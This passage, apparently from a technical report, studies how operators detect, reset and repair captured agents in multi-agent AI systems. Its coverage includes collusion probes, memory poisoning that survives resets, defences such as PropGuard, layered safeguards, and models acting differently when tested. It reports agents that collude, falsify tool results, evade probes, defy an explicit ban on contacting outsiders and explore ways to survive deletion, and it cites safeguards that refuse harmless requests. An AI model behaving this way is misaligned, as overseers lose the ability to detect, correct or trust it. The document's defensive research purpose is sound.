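| Where the unwanted end comes from | An instruction to collude | Planted text, tool results or memories |
| Main scores | AUROC 0.99–1.00 on blackjack | F1 0.92–0.97, with 4–7% false alarms |

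AcMAS also did well when agents worked at their own pace instead of in fixed rounds. On common-sense questions, its F1 was 0.95 with rounds and 0.94 without, while the F1 of the best detector based on a graph of messages fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Graph detectors trained on systems with fixed rounds may therefore be unreliable when components work at different times.

AcMAS is much less suited to detecting a goal that came from training. If every copy of the model has the goal, the "normal" average includes it and no copy stands out.

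#### The instruction or the decision

In both sets of experiments, the bad agents had received harmful instructions or planted material and the honest agents had not. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested whether the detectors were just picking up this difference. The study simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with the model Qwen3-14B. Some agents received the same instruction to collude as the others but refused it.

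The published type of probe did not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A rebuilt version of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents given no special instruction. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). When they removed the instruction and private messages from the model's input, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had mostly been detecting that text, although part of the drop may have occurred because the shortened input was unlike anything in the probe's training data.

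Another problem was that NARCBench's main test scores discussions after the vote. A simple rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option achieved an AUROC of 0.990 at that point, but it can't detect anything before the vote, when an operator could still intervene.

Activations contain some information about an agent's own decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instructions were gone. But it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

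They also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. The probe trained on agents instructed to collude separated the new agents from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The new agents had learned from colluders' replies, so the probe may have detected a trace of those replies rather than the goal itself.

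Collusion is even harder to detect when nobody asked for it. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to agents that had approved each other's work even though a fault stopped them from checking it properly. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the method. It is unclear whether those agents colluded or just judged badly.

A probe is most useful to an operator against a hijacked component, because the operator often does not know about the planted text. An alarm about a component that read the text and refused to follow it is still useful, since other components may have read the same text, but it is not a good reason to remove that component.

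### From an alarm to a suspect

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when captured components are rare. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, an alarm that ran during the discussion caught 93% of collusion attempts with false alarms set to 1%. Those rates are for whole discussions, but suppose a probe did equally well on single components. An operator checks 1,000 components, one of which is captured:

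- Expected correct alarms: 1 × 0.93 = 0.93
- Expected false alarms: 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10
- Chance that a flagged component is the captured one: 0.93 / (0.93 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

A flag is less reliable if the threshold does not suit the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee discussions and code reviews, a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At a 4% false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged component is the captured one falls to about 2%. The operator can correct this by resetting the threshold using honest runs of the new task.

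After an alarm, the operator needs a second test that does not fail for the same reasons. Another probe would be a poor choice, because a component that has read and refused a planted instruction could set off both. A test of the component's choices under changed circumstances is better. Suppose it flags 80% of captured components and 2% of honest ones, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. A component that fails both tests then has about a 79% chance of being the captured one:

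(0.93 × 0.8) / (0.93 × 0.8 + 9.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.79.

The operator would run this test on about 11 components instead of 1,000, but the two tests together would catch 74% of captured components, down from 93%.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An honest component with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 days, if the days are independent. Rose and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total starts at 1, and each day the operator multiplies it by how many times more likely that day's score is if the component is captured than if it is honest. If the alarm sounds only when the total reaches 100, an honest component has at most a 1% chance of ever setting it off. If the total grew by a factor of 1.5 each day, the alarm would sound on day 12. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method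 at scale.

### Components that act rarely, delegate or know about the measurement

A component that acts on its goal once in 100 rounds barely changes its share of influence. The operator can partly correct for this by calculating a separate share for actions that are hard to undo, such as releases. Tests of the component's choices also need many trials. If a coder pursues its goal in only 1% of suitable situations, the operator needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once.

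An operator should track both the average and the highest of a component's probe scores, because each can miss behaviour that the other reveals. Suppose an honest component's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A captured component that scores 6 in one round out of 100 raises its average by only 0.06, which is well within normal variation, but its highest score stands out clearly. If it instead scores 0.5 higher in every round, the average reveals the change but the highest score hardly does. A probe may also react to an instruction before the component acts on it. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, a probe flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders never acted on their instruction.

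Delegation moves the visible work to other components. An influence graph can trace this work to its source if the log covers every step, as it did when METR traced work back to the coordinator among OpenAI's agents. The trace fails when a component passes on an idea through an unrecorded channel or rewords it beyond recognition. A probe may find nothing unusual in the helpers, because they can treat their tasks as ordinary work. The probe then has to detect the one component with the goal, and a lone colluder was the hardest case for Mohsin and Rahman's probes. Replacing the suspected component in a copy of the whole system is a better test for delegation, because the helpers' behaviour should change when the source of their work does.

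A component that knows about the measurements can keep its share of influence near its usual level, though this also limits how much it can steer. It can also behave well whenever it recognises a test. To make tests harder to recognise, the operator can build them from real tasks and sometimes change conditions in the live system, for example by blocking the library.

Probes also work less well when agents know about them. One of Mohsin and Rahman's detectors caught 87% of attempts when agents did not know about it, 71% when they did, and 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Most scores had simply shifted down, so a lower threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents had no training in evasion, and a model that has learned to fool a probe could be much harder to catch.

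### Which records must be out of reach

These measurements are only as reliable as the records behind them. Yang and colleagues list control of shared infrastructure, such as the message router, the memory store or the monitoring service, as a separate starting point for attacks. No component should be able to change the following records:

- **Messages, assignments and reads**, with identities that the gateway assigns. Otherwise a component could make its own tasks appear to come from another.
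- **Tool calls and their results**, recorded outside the component's environment, where it cannot falsify them the way OpenAI's agents did.
- **Activations**, saved by the machine that runs the model before any component can touch them.
- **The model version, instructions and memory** in use at each step, which the operator needs to replay a run with one component changed.

Components should not be able to read the alarm thresholds, the probes' weights or the schedule of tests, because a strategic component could use them to evade the measurements.

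A company that uses a closed model through a vendor's interface normally sees only the text, so it can't save activations and would need the vendor to run the probes. An operator may therefore have to choose between a closed model that makes its reviewers more diverse and an open one whose activations it can inspect. Using different models for different components also adds work, because each model needs its own probe or its own average of normal activity.

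## Resetting state and removing a component that has been found

Even a good detector misses some captured components. Scheduled resets can clear some of these, because they happen whether or not anyone suspects a component. Once an operator finds a captured component, resetting it is often not enough, because its goal may survive in notes, files or other components.

### Resetting on a schedule

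Around 2000, the computer scientists Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov developed proactive recovery, a method of scheduled resets for groups of servers that hold copies of the same data. A hardware timer interrupts each server in turn. The server then restarts from code in read-only memory, gets new keys, checks its data against the other servers' data and replaces whatever is corrupt. The timer has to be outside the server's control because a compromised server could otherwise skip its reset.

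An attacker who takes over one server loses it at its next reset. To capture the group, the attacker has to take over more servers within one window than the group can tolerate, where a window is roughly the time between a server's resets. Any number of servers can fail over the years, as long as the number that fail in any one window stays within that limit.

A group needs extra replicas if it has to keep working during resets. Suppose n replicas reach decisions by exchanging messages, f of them may be faulty, and k are resetting at any time. A decision needs q matching votes, and q has to meet two conditions:

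- The faulty replicas may stay silent and the resetting ones cannot vote, so q ≤ n − f − k.
- Any two groups of q replicas must have at least f + 1 members in common, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1. At least one honest replica is then in both groups, and it will not support two conflicting decisions.

Together, these conditions give

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

Tolerating one fault while one replica resets therefore takes six replicas, with q = 4. With no resets, the rule becomes the Byzantine threshold of 3f + 1. The software system needs fewer reviewers because the gateway counts their votes. It only needs an honest majority among the reviewers who are not resetting, so n ≥ 2f + k + 1, and four reviewers are enough for one fault and one reset.

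#### What shorter windows gain

Suppose those four reviewers run on different models, and an attacker captures each one independently at a rate of 0.01 an hour, or about once every 100 hours. The system can tolerate one captured reviewer but not two. To keep the calculation simple, the operator resets all four at once, and a reset takes no time. The chance that a given reviewer is captured within T hours is

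p = 1 − e^(−0.01T),

and the chance that two or more are captured is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

| Time between resets | One given reviewer captured in a window | Two or more captured in a window | Two or more captured in the same window at least once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21.3% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 12 hours | 11.3% | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| 6 hours | 5.8% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 0.06% | 1.4% |

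Hourly resets reduce the daily risk from about 20% to 1.4%. Halving a short interval between resets makes two captures in the same interval about a quarter as likely, but there are twice as many intervals, so the daily risk roughly halves.

#### When the gain disappears

The calculation holds only if the reviewers are captured independently and each reset removes the goal. If all four run on one model that learned the goal in training, even resetting them every minute would not help.

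Shared state causes a similar failure. Suppose the reviewers share a notes file that the reset leaves alone. A captured reviewer writes its goal into the file, and the others adopt it when they read the file. One capture is then enough, and the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 4 × 24) ≈ 62%.

This figure is the same for hourly and daily resets, as long as the captured reviewer writes its note before it is reset. Hourly resets would therefore lower the risk to 1.4% without the shared file but leave it at 62% with the file. Outside text can have the same effect, because the fresh reviewer will read any sentence planted in a code change still waiting for review, just as the old one did.

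Components can also pass a goal to one another directly. When the operator resets components in turn, a captured component may convert another before its own reset, and the second may later convert the first again. With daily resets at staggered times, a newly captured component has about 12 hours on average before its reset. If it converts another component every 10 hours, it converts about 1.2 before the reset, and the goal can keep spreading. With resets every 12 hours, it has about 6 hours on average and converts about 0.6, so the goal eventually dies out. Resetting everything at once would stop the spread in both cases if the operator also clears the shared state, but it interrupts the work.

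### What can carry a goal across a reset

To remove a goal, an operator has to clear everything that might restore it. The table applies this to a coder whose goal is to keep the unwanted library.

| Carrier | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A planted sentence in the coder's current conversation | Restarting the coder |
| Long-term memory | A private note that older products need the library | Deleting the note and every later note based on it |
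| Files | A code comment, a saved procedure or a cached copy of the library | Restoring files from before the capture |
| Other components | The planner, which now creates tasks that need the library | Resetting or correcting them at the same time |
| Successors | A program the coder started, or a replacement it briefed | Stopping whatever it started and withholding its briefing |
| Weights | A preference for the library in every copy of the model | Using a model without that preference |

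A restart clears only the first carrier. Of the others, researchers studied long-term memory most in 2026. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for outside content to get into it:

- The content tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant.
- The agent summarises a long conversation when it runs out of space.
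- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure that it can reuse.

Attacks through these routes succeeded about half the time on average in the two agent systems tested. Saved procedures are especially persistent if the agent also refines them. Each time a procedure runs without an error, the agent treats every step in it as confirmed, including a planted one, and builds later versions around those steps.

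Clearing the conversation has little effect once the content is in memory. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for a risky tool in an agent's memory, then cleared and rebuilt the session before giving the agent ordinary tasks. The agent chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and software, and never did so with clean or harmless memory.

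When the agent was corrected after going wrong, it relapsed every time, because the correction left the planted entry in place and a later task retrieved it again. Storing rules and preferences separately, and telling the agent that rules take priority, helped very unevenly, with the agent still choosing the risky tool in 3% to 100% of trials. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may follow such an instruction more reliably.

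#### Copies of the original entry

Deleting the entry that first held the planted text may not be enough either. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a tool result during an agent's first task. The agent then continued with other tasks, starting each with a fresh context and whatever its memory system retrieved. They compared five memory systems, first using a basic instruction and then one that another AI had refined against each system.

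| Memory system | Later tasks affected, basic instruction | Later tasks affected, refined instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The researchers also recorded whether the planted text came from the original entries or from entries the agent wrote or changed later. On average across the five systems, later entries were involved in 28% of the retrievals that contained the basic instruction and 50% of those that contained the refined one. In all those cases, deleting only the original entries would have left a copy behind.

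#### A delay of 46 hours

A goal or instruction can also stay inactive long enough for a system to seem free of it. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes Emergence World 2, a 16-day simulation whose results the startup Emergence released in September 2026. The agents lived in virtual towns of ten, where they could work, vote, build tools and store memories.

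According to Inc. Russia, the researchers sent the agents messages containing malicious links or instructions. Agents in all seven towns that faced this attack recognised the danger and warned the others, but some still saved the content as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science notes that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

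An operator should choose a restore point from before the harmful content entered memory, not just from before the first visible harm. In this case, restoring the agent's memory to its state one day before the second attempt would have restored the link too. An operator who keeps daily backups for only a week cannot use them to undo an entry that stays inactive for ten days. This was one agent in a simulation designed to expose weaknesses, so it does not show how common such delays are.

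#### Keeping track of where memories came from

A memory system can reduce this risk by recording the origin of each entry when the agent writes it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a design in which information from an untrusted source cannot authorise a consequential action unless the system has explicitly raised its status. No attacks succeeded with this defence, compared with 51% to 61% without it, even when eight sessions separated the planted entry from the harmful action. The defence also blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four attacks from other papers, and agents completed as many ordinary tasks as they did without it.

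This is strong evidence for protection against planted text, but if a component learned its goal in training, its notes may have a trusted origin. The operator would still have to keep those notes away from the component's replacement.

### Whether incomplete purges leave harder goals behind

Anderson argues that removing rogue groups of agents selects for more covert and persistent ones, because groups with obvious or weakly held goals disappear first. He also expects the survivors to be more ambitious.

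Suppose, for example, that 100 components have unwanted goals, of which 90 are easy to find and 10 are hard. Each purge removes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. After one purge, 9 easy and 7 hard ones remain, so the hard share has risen from 10% to 44%. After two purges the hard share is 84%, but only about six components with unwanted goals are left, so the system is safer even though most of those six are hard to find.

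The danger grows if components that survive the first purge pass their goals to others. If this continues until 100 components have goals again, about 44 will have a hard-to-find goal. If the 84 vacancies are instead filled with new goals from the original source, in the original proportions, only about 15 will. Anderson's argument therefore depends heavily on survivors passing on their goals.

Anderson's main example is the message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt. It fits the second case better, because the agent that started the main new board did not get the idea from a surviving message. Anderson calls the evidence on ambition mixed, because the agents kept to the modest goal of doing well on their evaluation.

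The refined instructions in *MemoryDojo* come closer to a test of selection. An AI proposed new versions of an instruction, tried them on practice tasks and used the results to guide further versions. The final versions affected more of the later tasks in every memory system and spread to more entries. This shows that repeated selection can produce text that persists better. But the AI searched deliberately, and it selected for influence on later tasks rather than for surviving a purge.

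In one of Emergence's towns, the agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, decided to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that this shared goal survived four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions. When the researchers finally closed the route, the agents adopted a "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages. The goal was persistent, but the agents had pursued it through public channels, and there were no rival goals for the restrictions to select among.

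Selection for goals that survive purges is therefore plausible wherever components can copy goals from one another, but there is little evidence so far that such goals also become more ambitious. A coding component could hide its preference for a library very well without wanting anything more. An operator can limit this selection by clearing every component that carries the goal in one purge, since a series of partial purges gives the remaining copies time to spread.

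Anderson also suggests a slower route through training data. Accounts of such incidents will probably enter the text that future models learn from, and filtering may not remove every trace. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but repeated incidents could make later models more likely to form similar groups.

### What to do after a detection

Suppose both a probe and a test of its choices have flagged coder 2. The operator can respond in six steps:

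1. Freeze all the components at once and hold every action that would leave the system.
2. Copy their contexts, memories, files, messages and running programs to storage that no component can reach.
3. Revoke coder 2's permissions and replace every key it could have read.
4. Trace what influenced coder 2 and what coder 2 influenced.
5. Clean or replace the affected components and shared files.
6. Restart the system in a closed copy, and return it to live work only after it has passed further tests.

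Freezing comes first because a strategic component may react to any sign that the operator has found it. If coder 2 notices that a permission has stopped working, it can warn an accomplice or save its goal somewhere else. Barkley reports that Emergence's agents explored ways to survive deletion when they believed people might shut the experiment down. Freezing only coder 2 would leave any accomplice free to act.

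The operator has to save a copy of the context and memory before resetting anything, because a reset erases them and they could show where the goal came from. The copy also makes the decision easier to reverse if coder 2 turns out not to be the goal-directed component. The operator should keep the replacement from reading the copy, since it may contain the planted text.

Revoking coder 2's account does not cancel keys it has passed to others. If the system uses the signed tokens from CAPMAS, whose permissions components can narrow but not widen, the operator can change the issuer's secret to invalidate every token based on the old one, including those coder 2 gave away. Honest components will also need new tokens, but they are already frozen. The operator also has to cancel scheduled jobs and stop any programs that coder 2 started.

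Tracing backwards may reveal that coder 2 got the idea from a bug report, which other components may also have read. Tracing forwards shows how much work needs checking. In the earlier example, 10 tasks and 14 changes by other components traced back to coder 2's comment, and coder 2 wrote 20 changes itself. The operator would check those 44 items first, out of the week's 100 tasks and changes. The other 56 could also be affected, because the trace may be incomplete.

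The restarted copy should take the same test of its choices that flagged coder 2, and the tests have to continue long enough to catch planted instructions that persist in memory. In *MemoryDojo*, agents using one memory system still carried out planted instructions in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

### Removing components or repairing them

A component that has adopted another's goal can keep spreading it after the source is gone. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call such components infected, to distinguish them from the attackers that converted them. In one experiment, they let attackers act for a single round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with the infected components. After three rounds, the attack success rate under the first defence was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks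 through tools.

INFA-Guard therefore treats attackers and infected agents differently. A detector reads the agents' messages over successive rounds and estimates whether each agent is an attacker, infected or honest. It also uses the layout of the team, since an infected agent must have received the goal from a neighbour. The defence replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. Infected agents continue working, but a language model removes the harmful content from their replies.

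Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, try to repair the history that led to the harm:

1. The system records each agent's replies, incoming messages, memory and tool results in every round.
2. A fast detector marks suspicious points in this record.
3. A trained AI inspector follows the links from those points to find the path along which the harm may have spread.
4. A diagnosis checks each point on the path and identifies the earliest harmful ones.
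5. The system corrects those sources, for example by cleaning a memory entry or running a tool again.
6. It replays the later steps in order, so that affected agents redo their work from corrected information.

Yan and colleagues compared both methods with G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that cuts the links of suspected agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the agents worked in a chain.

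| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted prompts, common-sense questions | 52.0% | 26.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |
| Planted prompts, general knowledge | 40.7% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Planted prompts, mathematics | 24.7% | 23.0% | 24.3% | 8.0% |
| Tools | 44.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Memory | 29.3% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

PropGuard did best against every attack. On average, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time against PropGuard, 20% against INFA-Guard and 21% against G-Safeguard. This suggests that finding and correcting the source is worth the extra work.

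The size of the advantage is less certain, because each research group tested its own method against its rivals. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, attacks through tools succeeded 2.1% of the time against INFA-Guard, compared with 20.0% in the table. The two sets of tests used different team layouts, which may explain part of the difference.

Both methods also have drawbacks for the software system. INFA-Guard copies the replacement's model along with its role, memory and tools. If the operator replaced a captured reviewer this way, two reviewers would run on the same model and be more likely to fail together. The operator should instead keep a spare reviewer that runs on a different model from the others.

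PropGuard can replay the planner's tasks and the coders' changes, but it cannot take back a version that customers have already installed. It also needs a complete record that no component has falsified. If coder 2 had faked a tool result, the replay might start from the false result and reproduce the harm.

The attacks in both studies came from planted prompts, memories or tool results, and the agents' models had no unwanted goals of their own. If a sentence planted in a bug report misled the planner, the operator can remove it and have the planner redo its tasks. If the goal came from the planner's training, the operator needs a different model. When the source is unclear, the operator can rerun the task in a closed copy of the system with the suspicious text removed. If the behaviour continues, replacing the planner is safer than trying to repair it.

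### The cost of acting

Every reset discards useful memory along with any unwanted goal. A coder that loses its notes each night has to learn the product's quirks again, and its partners may have to repeat explanations. The operator can reduce this loss by restoring a checked copy of the notes instead of an empty file. If a person checks a new copy every week, a reset loses at most a week of lessons. The check depends on the person recognising a harmful note, which may look like an ordinary remark about older products.

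An empty memory can also make the next attack more effective. With Letta, one of the systems in *MemoryDojo*, the planted instruction affected about 15% of later tasks when memory started empty, but none when it started with about 50 ordinary conversations. Ordinary conversations also weakened the effect in the other four systems, probably because the planted text had to compete with other entries for retrieval. But they are not a dependable defence, since the planted preference still worked in 92% to 100% of trials when Xu and colleagues added 100 harmless records to their agents' memory.

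Removing the wrong component loses what it has learned and may remove a check on the goal-directed one. Zhou and colleagues also tested AgentXposed, a defence with a mode that expels suspected agents. On school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with no defence and 35.7% with this mode. This may be because the mode expelled honest agents whose answers would have outweighed the false ones. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, expelling suspects made almost no difference on the same problems.

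The operator can estimate when removal is worthwhile. Let P be the chance that the suspect is captured, c the cost of removing an innocent component and h the cost of leaving a captured one in place. Removal has the lower expected cost when

P > c / (c + h).

If leaving a captured component in place does three times as much harm as removing an innocent one, the operator should remove a suspect when the chance that it is captured exceeds 25%. In the earlier example of 1,000 components, that chance was about 9% for a suspect flagged by the probe alone and about 79% for one that also failed the second test, so the operator should wait for the second test. If leaving a captured component does 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the probe's flag is enough to justify removal. But acting on that flag alone would mean removing about eleven innocent components for every captured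 one.

Holding a component's actions is much less disruptive than removing it, so the operator can hold them at a lower probability that the component is goal-directed, while the second test runs. A strategic coder might still get a reviewer wrongly flagged, for instance by sending it text that sets off the probe. The operator should therefore check where the suspicious text came from before removing the component that read it.

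The repair can also do lasting damage if the system writes its own rules after an attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks on such a defence. The defence detects a real attack and stores a rule that blocks similar ones, but the rule also keeps blocking legitimate work. In the software system, a rule against all outside libraries would block the unwanted library and many that the product needs. A person should approve each new rule, test it on past changes that were harmless, and set a date for reviewing it.

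## Testing whether the defences work together

A defence that works on its own can weaken another when the two are combined. For example, separate environments slow the spread of a planted sentence, but they may also deprive the reviewer of the context it needs to notice that nobody asked for a library. An operator therefore has to test the assembled system while one of its components pursues a hidden goal.

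### Placing a hidden goal in each role

The test needs a closed copy of the system with realistic tasks and no real customers. The operator gives one component a hidden goal, such as keeping the unwanted library, and lets the copy run for several days so that notes build up and scheduled resets take place. The operator then repeats the test with the goal in each of the other roles, and in pairs of roles to check for collusion.

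Each test also needs comparison runs that start from the same tasks, files and memory. Suppose a coder with the hidden goal produces these results:

| Version of the system | Other components' changes that use the library |
|---|---|
| No hidden goal, defences on | 3% |
| Hidden goal, defences off | 40% |
| Hidden goal, defences on | 12% |
| Hidden goal, defences on, coder's messages and notes hidden from the others | 4% |

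The defences work fairly well, cutting the coder's effect from 37 points to 9. Eight of the remaining 9 points disappear when the other components cannot read the coder's messages and notes, so the operator should restrict those next. If two components are colluding, the operator should instead keep the link between them and replace one with an honest component.

Few published tests make such comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of composite systems. Twenty-one studied attacks that could also work on a single agent, but only 6 of those ran the attack on one. Thirty-six needed a comparison that kept the same team and changed only the relation under study, and 12 of those included one.

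The version of a test without defences shows whether there is anything to defend against. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for running paired tests, with and without defences. In one scenario, agents colluded over the assignment of software tasks but gained no advantage even without a defence, so the scenario could not show whether any defence worked.

In their coding tests, a monitor that checked each action reduced the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%, but a colluding pair succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. Each partner's actions could look harmless on their own. An operator who had tested only one compromised agent at a time would have greatly overestimated the monitor.

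The software system has five distinct roles and 11 distinct pairs of roles, counting two coders as a pair, which makes 16 cases to test. At 300 five-day runs per case, testing them all would take 24,000 days of operation. Running copies in parallel would help, but most operators would still have to start with the most dangerous cases, such as the planner alone and a coder with the reviewer.

### Deciding beforehand what counts

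The operator should write down the criteria before the first run. Otherwise it is tempting to choose, after seeing the results, a definition that the defences happen to meet. For the software system, the criteria might be:

| Outcome | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Capture | More than 10% of the other components' changes use the library on two days in a row, although no request asked for it |
| Detection in time | Someone or something holds the changes before a version with the library reaches customers |
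| Recovery | Over the next 50 tasks, use of the library stays within the range of the honest runs, no copy of the goal remains in memory, and none of the component's old keys work |

The criterion for recovery covers 50 tasks because some instructions planted in *MemoryDojo* still worked more than 30 sessions later. An operator has to continue the test past the alarm to learn anything about the repair. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

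A single "attack success rate" can hide these differences. Suppose the coder writes the library into its own code in all ten runs, gets it merged in six and gets it to customers in two. The success rate is then 100%, 60% or 20%, depending on what the operator counts. Thirteen of the 44 audited evaluations included such a rate, but the rates were based on different events, so they are not comparable.

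Alarm thresholds also need to be set. In the *ORBIT* coding tests, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, although the agents usually recovered by trying again. A higher threshold removed these false alarms but increased the single compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

### Why failure rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose a bad change reaches customers only if both the reviewer and a probe miss it. The reviewer misses 20% of bad changes and the probe misses 10%, so multiplying the two suggests that 2% get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

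P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The second term is the covariance from the theory of coincident failures. In this example the square root is 0.12, so the chance that both miss is 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Bad changes that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
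| 0.67 | 10% |

If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 8% of bad changes get through, four times the 2% that multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The reviewer then adds little, because the probe alone would let through 10%. The correlation cannot exceed 0.67 here, because the changes that both layers miss cannot outnumber those the probe misses.

The formula does not cover a coder that adapts its changes to the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three measures of joint failure:

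- **Shared vulnerability:** the coder adapts to each layer separately, and the operator counts the goals it achieves against both.
- **Shared misses:** both layers check the same changes, and the operator counts those that both miss.
- **Failure of the assembled system:** the coder faces all the layers at once, and the operator counts what gets through.

The coder's success rate against each layer alone can differ widely from its success rate against the layers together, and only the combined rate shows what the operator will face. Suppose the coder can get the library past the reviewer only in a very long change, and past a fixed limit on length only in a short one. It can then always beat either layer alone but never both together.

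Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on safeguards meant to stop a small 2023 chatbot from answering harmful requests. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded in 300 attempts per combination. For the prediction, the researchers attacked the layers one at a time and counted the requests that got past every layer.

| Layers | Predicted | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
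| Two filters on the wording | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| A probe and a cautionary instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| A wording filter and a vote over altered copies of the request | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six of these layers | 47% | 57% | 65% |

No pair of layers did better than its stronger layer alone. Using all six layers together did help, but less than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. That calculation gives a combined failure rate of about 14%, a quarter of the actual rate.

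Much of the correlation came from the requests. Two independent rounds of attacks on the chatbot without safeguards succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. An operator should therefore run the test twice without defences before concluding that two layers share a weakness.

Layers can also interfere with ordinary work in ways that separate tests miss. After the researchers added a seventh safeguard, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer in separate tests, but the assembled system refused 83. The seventh safeguard, a separate model that judged requests and answers, was by far the strongest. It let through 3% of attacks when tested alone, but 19% when the researchers used another method of attack.

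The exact figures probably do not apply to current systems, because the chatbot was weak and several safeguards blocked almost nothing. An operator can still use the procedure to find out whether a new layer is worth adding.

### What 300 trials without a capture show

Suppose the operator runs 300 independent trials and sees no captures. If the true chance of capture per trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

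p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials, it gives 1%. If each trial represents a working week, a 1% rate means a 41% chance of at least one capture in a year.

The trials also have to be independent. If the operator runs 30 tasks ten times each and the result depends almost entirely on the task, the operator has only about 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. Notes left over from one trial can also affect later ones, so every trial should start from the same saved state.

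The rule is of very little use for a component that behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the 300 trials, only about 30 are informative, and the upper limit on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test is again about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports more mixed results. The effect varied in size and direction between models, and changing the written reasoning of open-weight models had little or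 no effect on their answers.

A clean test record can mislead even if the model didn't recognise the test. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers further trained a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but still gave many when its instructions described a coding context. The operator should therefore test the component with the instructions, tools and kinds of task it will have in live work.

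### Why one system's results do not carry over

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 designs that differed in roles, communication and memory. They gave each system harmful user requests and measured how often it completed them. The web browsing tests used six models, and the desktop and coding tests used only some of those six. The table shows results for GPT-4o, an older model.

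| Layout | Harmful browsing tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% |
| Star: all messages go through an orchestrator | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | 16% | 42.5% |
| Mesh: agents talk directly | 7% | 20.6% |

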